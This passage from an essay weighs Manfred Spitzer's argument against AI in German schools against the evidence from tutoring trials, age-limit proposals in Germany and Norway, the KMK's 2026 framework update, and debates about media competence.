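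The results of these trials may differ partly because of who starts the conversation. In the British schools, the platform opened a chat when a pupil's answer showed a misconception, whereas in Tennessee pupils mostly had to decide whether to ask for help. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice, because students were not asking it for help on their own. But the trials also differed in the students' age, the subject and what the students would otherwise have been doing, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

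### What German education researchers conclude

In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*, Scheiter, Bauer and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for German teachers. They share Spitzer's main worry. They write that learning a skill takes repeated, deliberate practice, and that students who keep handing important exercises to AI may never learn the skill or may lose it. They call this a "deskilling effect" and see the danger mainly in general tools such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for teaching.

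Unlike Spitzer, some researchers conclude that a technology's effect on learning depends on how well people use it, not on the technology itself. Much of their evidence comes from intelligent tutoring systems, programs that give students hints and choose exercises based on their mistakes. Meta-analyses found that students learned more with these programs than from ordinary whole-class teaching or from working alone with textbooks. The programs worked better alongside teaching than in place of it.

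Most of this research, including the chatbot meta-analyses that Scheiter and colleagues cite, is older than ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that there was still little evidence on generative AI. In those meta-analyses, the benefits were largest at first and faded as the novelty wore off. Spitzer could also reply that many tutoring systems don't fit his definition of AI, which is computers that imitate brain functions and learn from data. These systems instead follow knowledge that people have programmed into them. The success of these older programs suggests that software can teach, but it doesn't show whether pupils learn from ChatGPT.

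The review cites a study of language models in which AI feedback helped secondary pupils revise their texts and motivated them more. This supports the SWK's hopes for feedback, but it has the same weakness as the sunscreen experiment, because a better text written with AI does not show that the pupil will write a better one without it. Scheiter and colleagues add that feedback from language models is often general and varies a lot in quality, and that weaker pupils may find AI tools hard to use well.

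### Is AI the problem, or getting the answer?

Spitzer concludes from the three studies he cites that using AI for learning leads to more superficial work, less mental activity and less learning. If this were true of all AI use, students would also learn less with an AI tutor. But students made gains in Ghana and in the Harvard physics course, and the Turkish tutor group lost practically nothing. Gerlich's survey and the EEG recordings fit Spitzer's general claim, but they fit about equally well with the claim that only some ways of using AI are harmful.

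The narrower claim, that AI harms learning when it supplies the answer, explains more of the evidence. The Turkish experiment is the best test because both AI groups used the same model and differed in whether it would give them answers. The claim could also explain why ChatGPT users did worse than search engine users in the sunscreen experiment and the MIT study. Students using a search engine still have to read the pages they find and put them into their own words, while ChatGPT can supply finished sentences.

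Even if the narrower claim is right, a tutor that holds back answers may not help. The Turkish students who had one did no better in the exam than those without AI. Some students might also come to rely on a tutor's hints, or study less when they know help is available.

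## Spitzer's advice to schools and parents

Spitzer concludes his 2025 editorial by saying that schools must not use AI, because he thinks everything known so far suggests that it harms learning and encourages cheating. His advice makes no exception for AI tutors that withhold the answer. He adds that schools must discuss AI and prevent its misuse.

Spitzer assumes that pupils, like everyone else, want the biggest result for the least effort. If they want a good mark, ChatGPT is the obvious choice. He thinks the goal should instead be a broad and deep education up to about the age of 20, which requires pupils to use their brains as much as possible. The ban he recommends therefore covers the oldest pupils as well as the youngest.

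The editorial does not explain how schools should discuss a tool they may not use. A history teacher could print out a chatbot's account of the French Revolution and have the class look for mistakes. The pupils would not hand any work to the AI, and they would learn that finding errors takes knowledge, as Spitzer argues. But a strict reading of his ban might not allow even this.

### Handwritten essays and oral exams

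Spitzer's most practical suggestions concern exams. He reports with approval that American colleges are going back to essays handwritten in class without aids. Sales of blue books, the thin booklets used for such exams, rose by more than 30% at Texas A&M University, almost 50% at the University of Florida and 80% at Berkeley. A political scientist at Tulane University compared setting essays as homework to going to the gym and having robots lift the weights. Spitzer also expects more oral exams and one-to-one conversations, in which a teacher soon finds out what a student has learned.

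Detection software is a poor alternative. Spitzer describes an arms race between programs that detect AI-written text and programs that add mistakes and rare words to make it look human. Karsten Wolf, a vice-rector at the University of Rostock, says that many student papers contain clear signs of forbidden AI use, but that it is difficult to prove in a legally sound way.

The sales figures show that professors have changed their exams, but they don't measure whether students now learn more. Still, the supervised exams Spitzer recommends are a good idea even for schools that don't follow his advice to ban AI. In the Turkish experiment, only the exam without AI revealed that students had learned less with ordinary GPT-4. A pupil who knows she will have to write by hand in June also has a reason to practise in March, and she could practise with an AI tutor that comments on her drafts.

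These exams have drawbacks. A 15-minute oral exam for each pupil in a class of 28 takes seven hours. Spitzer points out that parents increasingly challenge marks through lawyers, and that a count of written errors is easier to defend in court than a judgement about oral work. An essay written in one sitting also cannot test whether a pupil can improve a text over several days.

German vocational schools may take the opposite approach. Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Berufliche Schulen sollen zu Innovationstreibern für digitales und KI-gestütztes Lernen werden* (2026) describes recommendations that top officials of the state education ministries approved on 12 November. The recommendations would give all learners equal access to AI and explicitly allow its use in exams, so that exams match the digital demands of work. This makes sense for apprentices who will use AI in their jobs. But apprentices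 are not yet the experts whom Spitzer trusts to check a machine's output, so a second exam without AI would be useful.

### No digital media before 14

Spitzer told parents in the interview with Moroder, "The less media, the better." He said that the World Health Organization (WHO) takes the same view, and that no media at all is best for children up to 14. He did not explain why he chose that age. His general reason was that young people spend ten hours a day with screens, which he said harms brain development and causes addiction. Stol.it reports that in his South Tyrol lecture he opposed digital media in schools and for children up to 14.

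The WHO supports only part of this. Its 2019 guidelines for children under five recommend no screen time for babies and one-year-olds and no more than an hour a day from ages two to four, with less being better. For ages 5 to 17, its 2020 guidelines advise limiting the time children spend sitting, especially recreational screen time, but set no limit in hours. Neither document recommends keeping a ten-year-old away from all digital media. Both are mainly about physical activity and health, so they contain little about whether a child learns more without a computer.

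### Limits by age

In his editorial, Spitzer quotes the SWK's proposed steps for restricting AI by age. Norway has already introduced age restrictions for the 2026/27 school year, which Ringendahl (2026) describes in *„Dolchstoß fürs Denken“*, an article for the German newsroom Correctiv.

| | Youngest pupils | Middle years | Oldest pupils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spitzer | No AI | No AI | No AI |
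| SWK | Largely none in primary school and at the start of lower secondary school | From grade 8, schools should consider regular use as a writing aid | Varied use for producing different kinds of text |
| Norway | No generative AI in school hours before 14 | From 14 to 16, very limited use under strict supervision | Schools teach AI skills to prepare pupils for university and work |

Spitzer objects that no studies support the SWK's age recommendations. He is right, but no studies support his own limit of 14 for digital media either. He also complains that the word "largely" still allows some AI in primary schools, and that the SWK does not explain how teachers could use it there without boring, overwhelming or discouraging children.

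He overstates the next step by turning it into a duty to work with AI, whereas the SWK writes that schools should *consider* regular use from grade 8, when pupils are about 13 or 14. But he has a good reason to worry about the age. He says that creative and reflective writing begins at about this point at the earliest, so pupils need to write a lot in the following years. The SWK also warns that language models hinder writing skills if they take over too early, and few 13-year-olds can write a long argument well. If "writing aid" means comments on a pupil's draft, the two positions are compatible. But the SWK also wants pupils to use AI increasingly for producing texts by the end of lower secondary school, which is much harder to reconcile with its own warning.

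Norway acted because test results were falling, according to Ringendahl. Falling results alone do not show that AI is responsible, just as Germany's weaker reading scores in 2022 did not. Norway and Spitzer both use 14 as the cutoff age, but his applies to all digital media and Norway's to generative AI during school hours. They also disagree about older pupils, whom Norway wants to prepare for AI at university and work.

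Age limits protect children who are still learning to read, write and calculate. They do less for older pupils, who can also use AI to avoid doing the work themselves. The students in Turkey who did worse after using ordinary GPT-4 were in high school, so a school that lets 16-year-olds use AI still has to decide what it may do for them.

### Three roles for AI

Tim Fütterer and colleagues at the University of Tübingen make this the central question of their 2026 policy paper, published by the Vodafone Stiftung, the telecoms company's foundation. The foundation also funded the paper, according to the university summary *AI in schools* (LEAD Graduate School & Research Network, 2026). The researchers drew on interviews and other contributions from more than 100 experts. They distinguish three roles rather than setting age limits.

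Suppose a pupil has to learn about photosynthesis. As a service provider, the AI writes her summary. As a teaching assistant, it explains the process at her level and sets her exercises. As a learning coach, it gets her to plan her work and think about how to check her understanding, so that she can later do this without AI.

Fütterer and colleagues are as critical of the service provider as Spitzer is. They compare it to an exoskeleton in a gym, which lets people lift more but builds no muscle. Experts may lose their abilities, while beginners may never acquire them, which Fütterer and colleagues call "skill-skipping". They think beginners should hand over a task only if society decides they no longer need the skill, and if the output is correct or the pupils can check it. Pupils should still work to understand complex subjects themselves.

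Unlike Spitzer, they want schools to use AI as an assistant and coach. They recommend training for teachers, quality standards for educational AI, and curricula that teach pupils to plan and monitor their own learning.

The evidence for the AI coach is thin. In a randomised trial with 371 pupils in grades 7 to 9, Fütterer and colleagues tested AI prompts that encouraged pupils to reflect on how the material was useful to them. The prompts helped keep pupils' sense of how useful the material was stable, but this does not show that they learned more. Many pupils did not want to use demanding learning strategies and expected the AI to give them the solution. In a separate school project in Baden-Württemberg, pupils usually ended the conversation after one answer. These findings fit Spitzer's expectation that pupils will choose the easy way, and are a serious problem for any plan that depends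 on pupils wanting a coach.

Florian Nuxoll, one of the paper's co-authors, teaches English and social studies in Tübingen. Ringendahl calls him one of Germany's leading experts on AI in education. After three years with AI at school, he now has pupils put all their devices away as often as possible so that they "really learn". He says they hand in much better essays with AI but no longer go through the learning process, which becomes obvious in exams. Nuxoll had no comparison group, but he has taught with AI and supports some uses of it, so his observations are harder to dismiss than letters from people who already agree with Spitzer. His practice shows that a teacher can keep AI out of many lessons without wanting to ban it from all of them.

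### The Dresden meeting and the ministers' decision

Germany's education ministers have become more open to AI. Middendorf (2026) dates this shift to January 2024 at the latest, when the SWK paper came out. In October 2024 the KMK, the ministers' joint conference, called for "age-appropriate" and informed use of AI in schools.

Spitzer encountered this attitude at the conference that Saxony's education minister, Conrad Clemens, held in a Dresden secondary school on 28 August 2025. By his account, he was the only speaker who did not favour more digital media and AI, and nobody else seemed to notice or mind the lack of data. He wondered whether Germany's decision-makers were themselves losing the ability to think critically.

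This is one participant's account of a debate in which he was outnumbered. His demand that ministers rely on established facts and data is reasonable, but a ban should meet the same standard, and the three studies he cites did not test schoolchildren over a school year.

Ringendahl reports that 14 of Germany's 16 states will offer schools a chatbot called AIS during the 2026/27 school year, and that the other two use a platform called Fobizz. The states' media institute developed AIS to meet strict data protection standards. Teachers can use it as an assistant or set up exercises for pupils, with a choice of all current language models. A chatbot that protects data can still give away answers, so the effect on learning will presumably depend on how teachers set up the exercises.

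The ministers updated their ten-year-old framework for digital education on 16 October 2026, Pölert (2026) reports in *KI-Update der KMK*. The original framework lists what pupils should be able to do by the end of compulsory schooling. The ministers added AI skills to its six existing areas, according to their press release, *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen* (bildungsklick). Pupils should learn to judge AI-generated content and its biases, be open about their use of AI, protect personal data, and deal with deepfakes and disinformation. Anna Stolz, the Bavarian minister who chairs the conference, said the ministers updated the framework because AI is changing how people learn and work.

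A school could teach much of this under Spitzer's ban, for example by discussing deepfakes the teacher has selected. But the ministers also want pupils to learn to use AI purposefully and creatively, which they can hardly do without using it.

### Does media competence exist?

Spitzer holds that telling true from false takes knowledge of the subject, and he would have another reason to reject the ministers' plan. He told Moroder that nobody can measure "media competence" or knows what it means, and that talk of it distracts from the knowledge children acquire from nursery school to university.

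Spitzer has a point that knowledge helps pupils catch a chatbot's mistakes. If a chatbot writes that Bismarck introduced a law as German chancellor in 1895, a pupil who knows that he left office in 1890 will notice the error. General advice to be critical does not tell her which dates to doubt. But she can also learn that chatbots invent sources and that she should look up a source before citing it, which helps in every subject, even those she knows little about.

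The claim that nobody can measure such skills is too strong. The international study ICILS tests the computer and information literacy of eighth-graders, and German scores fell significantly in 2023. According to Fuchs's *PISA 2029 und KI-Kompetenz*, the OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA school study. Spitzer could reply that these tests measure a mixture of knowledge and reading ability. That is a fair objection to calling media competence a single general skill, but it doesn't justify leaving its parts untaught.

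Media educators also mean more by the term than telling true from false. In *Schule und Internet*, Kerres (2010) describes approaches that aim to enable people to use media competently and to create surroundings that help them learn and develop. Losch, Jaschke and Michaeli (2025) argue in *Was alle über Künstliche Intelligenz wissen sollen* for teaching pupils about AI itself. Spitzer should have little objection, since how a language model works is subject knowledge too, and he spends the opening pages of his editorial explaining it.

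Some education researchers also criticise the idea of "AI competence". One of them, featured in News4teachers' *Alle reden über mehr "KI-Kompetenz" in der Schule* (2026), considers the concept problematic. Berger-Konen (2025), in *KI-Kompetenz*, uses educational theory to criticise the focus on competences and argues that education in a fuller sense includes reflection that goes beyond them. Kerres and von Querfurth (2026), in *Natürliche und künstliche Intelligenz*, consider the debate about AI literacy necessary but think it meets only part of the challenge. They object that competence is too narrow a goal, whereas Spitzer denies that any such general ability exists. One can accept either criticism and still want pupils to learn about AI.

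### AI at home

A school ban does not stop pupils from using AI at home. In a 2025 survey cited by Fütterer and colleagues, 84% of 12- to 19-year-olds had used ChatGPT, and half used it daily or several times a week. Ringendahl reports that nearly three-quarters used AI for homework, though this includes asking for an explanation as well as having the AI do the work. In an interview with the German internet-safety initiative klicksafe, Falck points out that children also encounter chatbots in Snapchat and WhatsApp. He concludes that they need to learn what the technology can and cannot do.

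Spitzer's exams are a partial answer. Pupils gain less from having ChatGPT do their homework if their marks depend on what they write or say under supervision. But a pupil who relies on it all year finds out that he has learned too little only in the exam, when there is little time left to catch up. To prevent this, teachers would have to move much of the practice into lessons, as Nuxoll does, or check often what pupils can do alone.

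Guidance at home is also unequal. Some 13-year-olds have a parent who makes them write their own draft before they open ChatGPT, while others have nobody who notices. If schools do not show pupils how to use AI for learning, those without guidance at home are likely to lose more. ÖAW's *KI-Tutoren* (2025), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, adds that AI tutors could help children from poorer or less educated families, provided schools have sound teaching plans, working technology and data protection.

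Spitzer would probably answer that digital media in class harm weak pupils most. He bases this on the study of phone bans in English schools. That study is good evidence for putting phones away, but not against using a supervised AI tutor like the one in Tennessee, where weak pupils' scores did not fall.

Spitzer could make a better argument from how easy chatbots are to use. Falck says they require hardly any technical understanding, so a school-leaver could presumably learn the basics quickly, while someone who has never learned to write an argument would need years of practice to catch up. This is a good reason to teach writing first, but a weaker reason to keep AI away from a 17-year-old who already writes well.
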